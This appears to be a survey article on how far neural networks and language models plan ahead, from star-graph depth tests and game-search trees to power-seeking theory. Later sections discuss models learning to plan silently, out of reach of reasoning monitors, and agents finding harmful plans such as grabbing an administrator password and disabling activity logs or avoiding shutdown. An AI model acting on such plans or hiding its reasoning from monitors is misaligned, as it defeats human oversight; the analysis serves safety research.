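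Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Before starting the next line, the model represented both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller and less capable model from Google. It also produced a rhyme, but they found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance.

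Nainani and colleagues use criteria similar to Hanna and Ameisen's. They count an activation as part of a plan if it represents a later token, and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes something in between, and stops the later token from appearing. They applied this test to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. Gemma planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the test was inconclusive for the other 36.

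In one of the planned cases, Gemma had to write code to sort a list by the second item in each entry. It wrote a comma near the start of the sorting command because it was already planning to write a "1" eight tokens later to specify the second item. Suppressing the "1" made Gemma close the bracket instead, and the program failed.

Another task gives a little evidence about breadth. An earlier version of Gemma, without training to follow instructions, was preparing for two different formulas at once and wrote the wrong one. Suppressing a symbol from the wrong formula led it to write the correct one. This result and the "rabbit" and "habit" example show that a language model can keep two possible continuations active, but neither study measured how many it can keep active at once.

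### How much of its own reasoning does a model foresee?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, used probes to test how much of this reasoning a model has worked out before writing it. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks.

In one task, the models had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list, and they counted through the list in writing. Until they reached the last digit, a probe could predict the final answer no better than chance. After they counted that digit, the probe was right 94% of the time for Qwen3-32B and 97% for the smaller model.

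On general knowledge questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply immediately. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early predictions reflect a rough impression rather than a finished plan. They also used probes to predict the next eight tokens of the reasoning. For the smaller model, the correct token was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy then fell on most tasks. Probes were also poor at predicting how long the reasoning would be, except on tasks where it could be inferred from the length of the question.

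The counting task shows only that the models don't know the answer early. Someone starting to count a pile of coins doesn't know the total either, but has a plan for finding it. On tasks with a fixed procedure like this, the probes could predict tokens further ahead. So this study is better evidence that models can't compute long results without writing out the steps than that they don't plan what to write.

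### A limit of a few steps

The most precise measurements of latent depth come from a task designed to rule out shortcuts. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested language models on a *star graph*, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central point. The model sees a shuffled list of connections and the end point of one branch. It must name the first point on that branch in a single forward pass, without writing any reasoning.

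Suppose the centre is 7 and the branches are 7–2–9–4, 7–5–1–8 and 7–3–6–0. If the target is 8, the correct first step is to 5. Finding this requires tracing a branch, for example by working back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5, because the connections from 7 to 2, 5 and 3 don't show which branch leads to 8. The length of the branches sets the depth of the problem, and the number of branches sets its breadth.

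Guessing is easier with fewer branches, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of branches. Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

Each model trained on problems of one depth at a time and received feedback only on whether its answer was right. The table shows how many of the five versions of the task (with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches) each model learned.

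| Model | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 4 of 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 |

The models either learned a version almost perfectly or stayed close to guessing. GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, a network of the same general type as the language models, but handled only two more steps.

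The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so they tested it with its written reasoning switched off. It reached five steps without solved examples in the prompt and seven with them. To count as reaching a depth, the model only had to do detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches. At six steps with examples, GPT-5.4's skill ranged from 0.36 to 0.76.

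### Why scale seemed to add breadth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis conclude that scale mainly improves the breadth of lookahead. Qwen2.5-7B perfectly solved problems with three steps and ten branches, on which the small transformer failed completely. But Qwen2.5-7B could not learn problems with four steps, whatever the number of branches.

This result shows that larger models can find one path among more distractions, but not that they search more widely. When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path between the target and the centre, which suggests that it worked backwards. A model that works backwards follows a single path, however many branches the graph has, and never needs to compare them. More branches still make the list of connections longer and more confusing.

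The star graph doesn't test problems without a known target, such as choosing a good first move in an open-ended task. In such problems, a network could not work backwards, and the number of options could matter much more.

### Is the limit one of learning or of ability?

Models that learned to solve five-step problems could also solve problems of up to eight steps, although training directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps had failed. They must therefore be able to carry out a longer search than they can discover by themselves.

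The method is hard to discover because tracing four steps of a six-step branch earns no more than tracing none. A model first learns to name any point next to the centre, which is no better than guessing. To improve, it has to find the whole method at once. Training on a mixture of short and long problems makes this easier. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers trained this way learned to look at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly.

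Even a model that has learned the method can apply it only to a limited depth. On problems deeper than those the models were trained on, many of the wrong answers were points further along the correct branch. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind. The model had worked back from the target but stopped before it reached the centre.

Other kinds of training may raise the limit further. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a method in which a language model runs its internal states several steps ahead before choosing the next token, which improved its performance on planning puzzles such as Sudoku. So seven steps is a result for GPT-5.4 on one task, not a general limit for neural networks, and developers have released stronger models since then.

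### Comparing the measurements

The studies measure lookahead in plies of chess, connections in a star graph or tokens of text, and these steps don't involve the same amount of planning. Eight tokens of code may express one simple decision, while a single ply may require choosing among 30 moves.

| Study | Network | Unit of depth | Furthest lookahead found | Evidence on breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
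| Jenner and colleagues | Leela without search | Plies in the best line | 3 | Not tested |
| Cruz | Leela without search | Plies in the best line | 7, with weak traces at the end | Compares at least two lines |
| Bush and colleagues | Sokoban agent | Moves until the level ends | No figure | Extends several routes at once |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | Tokens | Usually the token after next, sometimes a short phrase | Not tested |
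| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | At least 8 in one task | Two competing plans in one task |
| Xu, Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens, or steps of written reasoning | About 2 tokens on most tasks; the answer only after the last counting step | Not tested |
| Xu, Jettkant and Ruis | Six trained models and GPT-5.4 | Connections in a graph | 7 for GPT-5.4; 8 for the best trained models | Up to 10 branches in the problem |

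The figures also measure different things. The star graph measures the most a model can look ahead when nothing else will solve the problem, while the studies of ordinary text measure how much it looks ahead when it could often manage without planning. A model may be able to look seven steps ahead and still look only one or two ahead for most sentences. Hanna and Ameisen provide the best evidence that size matters, because they compared models from a single family. Planning was still improving with size at their largest model, which was small compared with the leading ones.

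### What changes when a model can write

These limits don't apply to an agent that can write down its intermediate steps. Each new token starts another forward pass, and the model can read what it has already written, so it only has to work out a little at a time. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path from the target back to the centre. After only 20 rounds of training updates, the models solved problems of 20 steps, the longest tested.

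The researchers see this as good news for developers who monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intentions, because a model that cannot make a long plan silently has to write it where a monitor can read it. Their results support this for tasks that resemble the star graph and for models trained in the usual way. But a harmful plan could be short, or could rely on steps the model has already memorized. Training can also teach a model to plan without writing. In one of their experiments, the small transformer first learned to solve the problem in writing, and was then trained with less and less of the writing. Afterwards it could look six steps ahead silently on problems with two branches, twice as far as it had learned to without this training.

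## What do search trees taken from written reasoning show?

Language models that write out their reasoning in a board game often describe lines several moves long, but the move they play seems to depend mostly on how each option looks one step ahead. This is the main result of Chen and colleagues, who tested language models on the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used with people. The models looked less far ahead in writing than people seem to in their heads, and models that considered more first moves won more often. The evidence comes from one game and models released in 2025 or earlier, and some of it could be explained in other ways.

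A model's written reasoning could contain a real search, but strong play doesn't show whether it does. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, points out that a model may be repeating patterns from its training data and that its explanation of a move may have little to do with how it chose the move.

### From text to trees

Chen and colleagues entered 27 models in a tournament, counting a model at two reasoning settings as two entrants. Each pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. On every turn, a model received the board in a compact notation, reasoned in writing and then gave its move. The researchers chose four-in-a-row partly because it is probably rarer on the internet than chess, which makes it harder for models to play from memory.

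For 13 of the entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the researchers could get at most a summary of the reasoning. The other 14, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, produced 9,696 readable *traces*, each containing the reasoning for one turn.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree. Suppose a player writes that it could take square (2,4), that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and that it could instead take (0,3). The tree then has two first moves, one of them with two replies. Simply searching the text for coordinates would overcount moves, because models also name squares while reading the board. Such a search found 18.1 squares per trace, whereas a human reader found only 6.3 that were being considered as moves.

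To check the judge, a person drew the trees for 140 traces by hand. The judge's trees had the same maximum depth as the person's in 98.6% of traces, the same number of first moves in 87.9%, and matched entirely in 75%. Trees that didn't match typically differed by a single move. The judge missed some deep moves but wrongly added about as many, so it did not make the trees look systematically shallower.

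The hand-drawn trees were very shallow. They contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, or about 5.7 first moves and 1.3 replies per turn, so at least three quarters of the first moves had no reply.

### Depth, breadth and winning

Chen and colleagues found that the longest line in a trace averaged between 1.0 and 3.5 plies, depending on the model, with a mean of 1.8 across models. Van Opheusden and colleagues had inferred a depth of 4 to 6 for people.

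Models with larger trees won more games, both overall and within families such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-120B, which produced larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. More reasoning evidently helped, but this comparison can't show whether the extra breadth or the extra depth was responsible.

To separate the two, the researchers fitted a linear regression across models:

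winning rate = a + b₁ × depth + b₂ × breadth.

The coefficient for breadth was 0.075 (p = 0.0025), and the coefficient for depth was −0.015 (p = 0.82). Models that considered more first moves tended to win more than others with equal depth, but looking further ahead was not linked to more wins when breadth was equal.

The finding about depth is uncertain. Only 14 models had readable traces, and those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Calculating back from the p-value gives a plausible range of about −0.16 to +0.13 for the true depth coefficient, so an extra ply could be worth as much as an extra first move. No model averaged more than 3.5 plies, so the regression can't predict what a much deeper search would achieve.

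### Four rules for choosing a move from a tree

A line of play can appear in a trace without influencing the choice of move. Chen and colleagues therefore compared four rules for choosing a move from a tree. All four use the human model's evaluation function h, which counts patterns such as three in a row, with weights fitted to each language model.

- The *no-tree* rule ignores the trace and evaluates the position after every legal move.
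- The *myopic* rule does the same, but only for first moves that appear in the trace.
- The *full-tree* rule evaluates the leaves of the tree and backs up their values by minimax.
- The *discounted* rule gives each position with moves below it the value (1 − γ) × h + γ × m, where m is the best value below it for whoever is to move.

The discounted rule becomes the full-tree rule at γ = 1 and the myopic rule at γ = 0. In this invented example, higher values are better for the player:

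| First move | Value right after the move | Values after the replies in the trace | Full-tree value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −5 and 2 | −5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | no replies | 2 |
| D | 7 | move not in the trace | none |

The myopic rule favours A. The full-tree rule favours B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply that leaves the player at −5. The no-tree rule favours D, which the player never mentioned. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 6 − 11γ and B is worth 4 − γ, so B is better when γ is above 0.2.

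Each rule gives a move a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the move's value. The myopic rule gives A a probability of 87%, while the full-tree rule gives it only 0.02%, so the myopic rule fits better on a turn where the player chose A. The better-fitting rule overall is the one that gives higher probabilities to the moves players made across all their turns.

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly in 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did in 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. Both tree-based rules also beat the no-tree rule, so the list of first moves in a trace helps predict the choice. It helped most for models that considered few moves, since a move on a short list is already fairly likely to be chosen.

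Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method could tell the full-tree and myopic rules apart. They generated artificial choices from each rule, and the fitting procedure identified the right rule both times for 12 of the 13 models. In another check, they replaced the patterns from human research with general counts of each side's pieces in every possible line of four. The myopic rule still fitted better for every model, but γ was no longer close to zero for three of them. It was 0.21 and 0.44 for the two versions of GPT-OSS-120B and 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In the example above, even 0.21 would change the choice from A to B, so these models may make some use of deeper positions when the stakes are high.

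The flatness of the trees could also put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. A position usually looks better right after a player's own move than after the opponent's reply. If a trace gives a reply to one first move and none to the others, the full-tree rule compares a position after a reply with positions before any reply. In the example, B is worth 4 right after the move. If C were worth 3.5 at the same point, the full-tree rule would still prefer C, because the player hadn't looked at any replies to it. If models look furthest along the moves they rate highest, the full-tree rule will tend to undervalue those moves. This could account for part of the rule's poor fit, and recovering artificial choices doesn't rule it out.

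A "myopic" model may still know something about the future. The evaluation function rewards three in a row because that threatens a win on the next turn. Knowledge of patterns can replace some of the search, as it does for chess masters.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A second experiment did not depend on the evaluation function. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 label each paragraph of a trace with the first move it discussed, the moves it imagined, and how many plies ahead each imagined move was. They then deleted some paragraphs and made the player choose again without further reasoning. They always deleted the final decision so that the player could not copy it.

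For Qwen3-Next-80B, the results were as follows:

| What the researchers deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Only the final decision | 2.1% |
| Also everything about the largest branch the player had rejected | 1.2% |
| Also everything about the move the player had chosen | 32.0% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the first ply put back | 4.1% |
| The same, but with paragraphs about the second ply put back as well | 3.7% |

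Across the three models tested, deleting the chosen branch changed 32% to 60% of moves. Restoring only the first-ply text reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%. The written reasoning therefore influences the move, and most of that influence remains without the deeper lines.

The deeper lines may still have had an influence when the player wrote them. A paragraph counts as first-ply text if the only imagined moves in it are first moves. Such a paragraph can include a verdict like "this move looks strongest", even if the player reached that verdict by looking four plies ahead. Once the verdict is written, the player no longer needs the analysis behind it. A stricter test would restore the proposal of the move but not the verdict on it.

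Even with the entire chosen branch missing from the trace, the models repeated their original move in 40% to 68% of cases. They may have found it again from the board or from the rest of the trace.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, also found a mismatch between written lookahead and choice in tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game. They trained small language models to play by rewarding good moves. The models sometimes wrote lookahead based on a false description of the board and still chose an optimal move. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of the same board only slightly more than half the time, whereas a player relying on correct search would do so far more consistently. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about larger ones.

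Chen and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might write out deep lines without using them. It may be unable to carry values back through a tree whose parts are scattered across a long text. It may have learned to respond to striking threats instead of comparing the positions its lines lead to. Or ignoring the deeper lines may be sensible, because if a model often loses track of the board, its predictions several plies ahead are unreliable. If so, models would start to use their deeper lines as they got better at following the position. The study doesn't test which explanation is right, but a gap between reasoning and choice is a problem for anyone who monitors the reasoning, whatever its cause.

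### Is the comparison with people fair?

The studies of people and language models used the same game but obtained their figures in different ways.

| | People (van Opheusden and colleagues) | Language models (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the search tree | Inferred from the moves people chose | Taken from the written reasoning |
| What "depth" means | Length of the line that looks best when the search ends | Longest line in the text |
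| Average depth in plies | 4 to 6 for most people | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| First moves considered | Every legal move, by assumption | Only those in the text |
| What went with better play | Depth, as people practised | Breadth, across different models |

Some of these differences make the gap look larger than it is. The method used for people tends to give high depth estimates (see the section on fitted models). It also covers planning that people never put into words, while the figure for language models leaves out any silent planning. Other language models have worked out several steps silently on the star-graph task, although that doesn't mean they do so in a board game.

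Other differences work in the opposite direction. The longest line in a tree is at least as long as the preferred one, so measuring both groups by their longest lines would increase the human figure. The human figure is also an estimate of lookahead that affects the choice, and if the myopic rule is right, the equivalent figure for most of the language models is about one ply, however much they write.

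The claim that people gain from depth and models from breadth is harder to assess. The human evidence comes from tracking the same people as they improve, while the regression compares models that differ in size, training and much else. Breadth also can't explain differences between people in van Opheusden and colleagues' model, because root breadth is the same for everyone. One could compare the two groups more fairly by asking people to think aloud while they play, or by fitting the human model to the language models' moves alone.

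### Newer models and a harder game

Nobody appears to have repeated this analysis with models from late 2026, but a study of Go comes fairly close. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 600 problems in which only one move, or one of a few, saves or kills a group of stones. The models either chose from four moves or had to find a move themselves. Another language model then turned their reasoning into trees, much as in the four-in-a-row study.

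These are the results on the easiest problems for the seven models that showed their full reasoning:

| Model | Correct, four options | Correct, free choice | Depth, free choice | Nodes, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% | 27.8% | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.3% | 17.0% | 4.5 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 16.0% | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.0% | 15.8% | 5.1 | 27.3 |
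| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.7% | 13.3% | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 34.2% | 10.0% | 3.7 | 17.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0% | 2.4% | 2.5 | 9.9 |

Every model did much worse without the four options. Bai and colleagues read the traces and found that the model often never mentioned the correct move, or mentioned it and then focused on other moves. This supports the view that coming up with the right first move is a large part of the difficulty.

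However, depth may still matter here. The four models that did best with a free choice had average depths of 4.5 or more, and the other three had 3.7 or less. The same four also branched more, and seven models are too few to tell whether depth or branching mattered. These depths include the verdict at the end of each line, so they are about one step higher than a count of plies would be. Even so, most are above the four-in-a-row average of 1.8. Models may write longer lines when a problem obviously calls for them, so the depth measured in one game may not be a fixed property of a model.

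The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 65% of the easy moves without being given options, compared with 49% for KataGo, a specialised Go program that was limited to 200 search steps. On the hardest problems, Gemini found 19% and KataGo found 42%. Gemini's developer publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the width and depth of a tree matter less than whether the model puts its effort into the correct branch. Half the weight in their measure of search efficiency goes to the share of effort not spent on wrong branches, and the measure tracked accuracy more closely than one based on text length. Some of that agreement is expected, because a model that favors the correct move will usually both write more about it and choose it. The study also didn't delete any reasoning, so it can't show whether the deeper lines influenced the answers.

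Other results suggest caution about generalising from one game. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compared models on 50 games, most of them new betting games. The strongest models pulled ahead mainly in games where the best action depends on how play unfolds. Lookahead would be expected to help in such games, but the comparison measured results, not search. *Playing Psychic* (2026) used the depth and root branching of reasoning trees to predict whether a model's answers to coding problems were correct. Trees can be useful outside games, but their depths are not comparable with plies, because a step in reasoning about a program is not necessarily a future action.

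### Choosing step by step in longer tasks

When an agent works on a long task, a poor early choice can spoil everything after it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that ordinary step-by-step reasoning handles such tasks badly because it amounts to a *greedy policy*, which always takes the action that looks best right now.

The experiments used questions that require agents to follow links through a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Most of the agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One version always followed the link with the highest immediate score. A second used *beam search*, which keeps the few partial paths with the highest total scores so far. A third used lookahead, simulating what would follow each link before choosing one. As questions required more steps, accuracy fell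 quickly for the first two versions and more slowly for the third.

Much of the performance gap came from the first step. Both versions without lookahead often chose *myopic traps*, links that score well immediately but lead away from the answer. All three versions performed about equally well when the researchers forced them to take a correct first step, and all three failed when forced into a trap.

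Wang and colleagues also proved that widening the beam doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep the best path. Suppose an agent keeps three paths, and its four possible first actions have immediate scores of 9, 8, 7 and 1. It drops the fourth action, even if only that action leads to a reward. For any beam width, there is a task in which this happens, and the loss can be arbitrarily large. There are also tasks in which every greedy agent gets no reward, while an agent that simulates just one step finds the best path.

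These proofs concern the worst case, where the immediate score may contain no information about what comes later. If the score already reflected long-term value, the greedy choice would be best. The proofs therefore don't show how often real agents fall into traps. The experiments imposed the greedy rule on the agents, whereas Chen and colleagues let models reason freely and found that the models wrote out lookahead but apparently didn't use it.

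In the two studies, breadth was associated with winning in four-in-a-row but gave only limited help in the database task. These results are compatible if the value of breadth depends on how well the agent can judge an option at first sight. In four-in-a-row, a good move often creates a visible pattern, so a player that considers more moves is more likely to notice a good one. In a myopic trap, the good option looks poor at first, so an agent that considers it will still reject it unless it also looks ahead.

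Wang and colleagues then built the missing lookahead into a system called FLARE. It runs a tree search similar to UCT around the language model, uses the results of simulated paths to choose the first action, takes that action, and plans again. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often outperformed the much stronger GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A program around a model can thus supply lookahead that the model's own reasoning lacks, so an agent may plan further ahead than the model would by itself.

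## When can a search find a harmful instrumental strategy?

A search can find a harmful plan if it keeps every step of the plan under consideration and looks far enough ahead to detect the benefit. In a simple model, a planner with a fixed budget is most likely to find the plan when its search depth equals the plan's length. This result changes greatly if the planner has good suggestions, if many harmful plans would work, or if it already values resources. An agent may also find a harmful plan and reject it. Most of the theory about power-seeking concerns which plans agents would prefer, not which ones they would find.

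### An illustrative model of discovery

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, and doesn't describe any real system. An agent has b options at every step. One harmful plan, L steps long, would pay off, but only at its last step. Until then it looks no better than anything else. The planner keeps w options at each step, picked at random, and looks d steps ahead. It keeps the right option at any one step with probability w/b, so

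P(find) = (w/b)ᴸ if d is at least L, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 10 options at every step, the plan takes 4 steps, and the planner can evaluate at most 4,096 end points.

| Steps ahead | Options kept at each step | Chance of finding the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 (all of them) | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.026 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.0016 |

A planner that looks three steps ahead can consider every option with only 1,000 end points, but it misses the plan because the plan takes four steps. A planner that looks four steps ahead covers 4,096 of the 10,000 possible sequences, which gives the 0.41. A planner that looks six steps ahead covers only 256 of those four-step sequences, because it uses the rest of its budget on steps after the plan has succeeded.

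Longer plans are much harder to find. A planner that looks six steps ahead finds a six-step plan only 0.4% of the time, and each further step multiplies the budget it needs by ten.

In this model, extra depth doesn't lower the chance of finding the four-step plan if the planner narrows its search late instead of early. A planner that keeps 8 options at each of the first four steps, then follows a single continuation from each end point, can look 12 steps ahead and still have a 0.41 chance of finding the plan. So someone who knows only that a planner looks 12 steps ahead with 4,096 end points can't tell whether the chance is 0.41 or 0.0016.

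Agents also plan more than once. If an agent picks new random options each time, a 0.026 chance of finding the strategy in one search grows to an even chance of finding it at least once in 27 searches. With a 0.0016 chance per search, this takes 433 searches. Repeating the search doesn't raise the chance if the agent drops the same options every time.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

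| Assumption changed | 3 steps ahead | 4 steps ahead | 6 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.41 | 0.026 | 0.0016 |
| Suggestions include each right step 95% of the time | 0 | 0.81 or more | 0.81 or more | 0.81 |
| 100 different plans would work | 0 | over 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| The planner values what it gains at the second step | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| The planner stops at an opening loss half the time | 0 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.0008 |

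**Suggestions.** Real planners rarely pick options at random. Leela's network proposes promising chess moves, and a language model tends to propose actions that resemble what it has read. If a planner keeps only two options at each step but its suggestions include the right one 95% of the time, it finds the plan with probability 0.95⁴, or 0.81, about 500 times the original figure for the narrowest search. But if the suggestions never include one necessary step, the planner won't find the plan however deep it searches. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) raises the possibility that developers could edit or filter the plans an AI considers, so that it never considers taking over.

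If 100 of the 10,000 sequences would work and they are scattered at random, a planner that looks six steps ahead finds at least one of them 93% of the time. How the working sequences are distributed matters as much as how many there are. If all 100 start with the same two steps, such as getting an administrator's password and then turning off the activity log, and any steps can follow, the planner's chance falls to 16% because it must keep both of those first steps.

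**Leaf evaluation.** Suppose the first two steps of the harmful plan give the agent control of extra machines, which its leaf evaluation scores highly. A search that keeps all 10 options and looks three steps ahead is then certain to find the harmful opening, whereas it would have no chance without that high score. An agent could acquire such an evaluation in training without ever having planned a theft.

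People sometimes stop exploring a sequence of actions when it reaches a large loss. A planner that does this half the time is half as likely to find a plan that opens with such a loss. If it always does this, it cannot find such a plan at any search depth.

Suggestions and leaf evaluations usually come from training, so their effect would be hard to estimate from the size and shape of a search tree.

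### Detecting rewards beyond the end of the search

The model also assumes that a planner learns nothing about what lies beyond its last step. Some search methods do learn about later steps, by continuing each line with random actions. Suppose a planner tries every option for three steps and then tries four random actions from each of the 1,000 end points. One end point lies on the harmful plan, and each random action from there has a 1 in 10 chance of completing it. The planner finds the plan with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, using about the same amount of computation as before.

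Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, used this idea to explain why reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, masters some tasks easily and fails at others. They analysed a simple learning method:

1. Try every possible sequence of k actions from the current situation.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the task ends. Do this m times and average the total reward.
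3. Adopt the first action of the best sequence, move on to the next situation and start again.

If a task has A possible actions at each step and lasts T steps, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience. Laidlaw and colleagues combined k and m into one number, the *effective horizon*:

H = k + log_A(m),

using whichever k gives the lowest H, and the smallest m that finds the best behaviour at least half the time. The method then needs T² × Aᴴ steps of experience. In the worst case, any learning method needs roughly T × Aᵀ / 2, so learning is much easier than the worst case when H is far below T.

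In a task with 10 possible actions at each of 50 steps, the effective horizon is about 50 if only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, because random actions almost never complete that sequence. If every correct action earns a point until the first mistake, the effective horizon is only about 3, ignoring a slowly growing term. It is still about 3 if all the points arrive at the end.

Delay alone therefore doesn't make a strategy hard for this kind of search to find. The harmful plan in the worked model is hard to find because completing only three of its four steps earns nothing. If an agent could take over half of another team's machines and get half the benefit, random attempts would sometimes earn part of the reward and guide the agent's search.

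To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues compiled complete maps of 155 tasks, mostly from video games. In 104 of the tasks, the best action was always the one that led to the highest average reward when all later actions were random. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found the best behaviour in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would succeed. Among tasks that PPO solved, the prediction correlated at 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the theory to tasks that involve chance.

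Training can also start from a system that already behaves sensibly, for example because it learned from human data. Its informed actions then replace the random ones, which has the same effect as better suggestions in the worked model. Laidlaw and colleagues report that their measure accurately predicted how much starting this way helped PPO on 82 tasks. The measure was less accurate when they added intermediate rewards, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for a second algorithm, DQN.

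The effective horizon measures how hard it is for *training* to find a strategy, not how far ahead the trained agent looks. It doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, which is a large part of what language models do. Computing it requires a full map of the task, so we can't yet use it to estimate how easily an agent working on the internet could find a harmful strategy.

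### Why many goals favour keeping options open

Even an agent that has considered every possible plan will choose a harmful one only if it prefers it to the others. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which actions would be best for most goals. Their agents behave optimally, so they overlook nothing.

They define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

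power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from situation s, with later rewards reduced by the discount factor γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each situation has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one situation for good, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can choose between two permanent situations has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. An agent that can choose among three has a power of 3/4.

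The discount factor affects how strongly goals favour such options. In a small example built on these definitions, an agent can accept shutdown or walk down a corridor to whichever of nine permanent situations it likes best. If x is the reward for being shut down, y the reward in the corridor and M the highest of the nine other rewards, avoiding shutdown is better when

(1 − γ) × y + γ × M > x.

On average y is 0.5 and M is 0.9, so avoiding shutdown is the better choice for a fraction 0.5 + 0.4γ of goals. An agent that gives weight only to the next step (γ = 0) has no tendency either way. The share is 70% at γ = 0.5 and 90% at γ = 0.99. Changing γ changes only how much weight this agent gives to the future, because it knows exactly what lies beyond the corridor at every value of γ.

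Turner and colleagues proved some of their results for every discount factor. If the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of all the futures open after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many goals. They count goals by taking any assignment of rewards to situations and considering every way of rearranging those rewards among the situations. Few real choices meet the condition exactly.

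Turner and colleagues proved broader results only for agents that don't discount the future at all (γ = 1). Only where such an agent ends up in the long run counts toward its goal, so most goals favour avoiding a shutdown that would leave it in one situation forever. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for instance, most goals favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score. They conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

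More power isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues constructed a case in which one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the route to less power is the better choice for two thirds of random goals.

They also considered agents with limited knowledge. In their example, a door on the left leads to two possible end points, and about half of the actions lead to each. A door on the right leads to three, but two of those are each reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. By the original definition, the right-hand door offers more power. But an agent that explores at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, so in practice the left-hand door gives it more choice.

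Turner and colleagues therefore define a second kind of power, based on the best behaviour the agent knows about. With random rewards between 0 and 1, this agent has power 0.5 if it can only act at random, 0.75 once it can reach three of the five end points, and 0.83 once it can reach all five. So an agent can gain power just by discovering more of what it could already do. This is the part of the theory most relevant to search, although they did not relate this kind of power to breadth or depth.

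They caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### When power predicts what an agent will do

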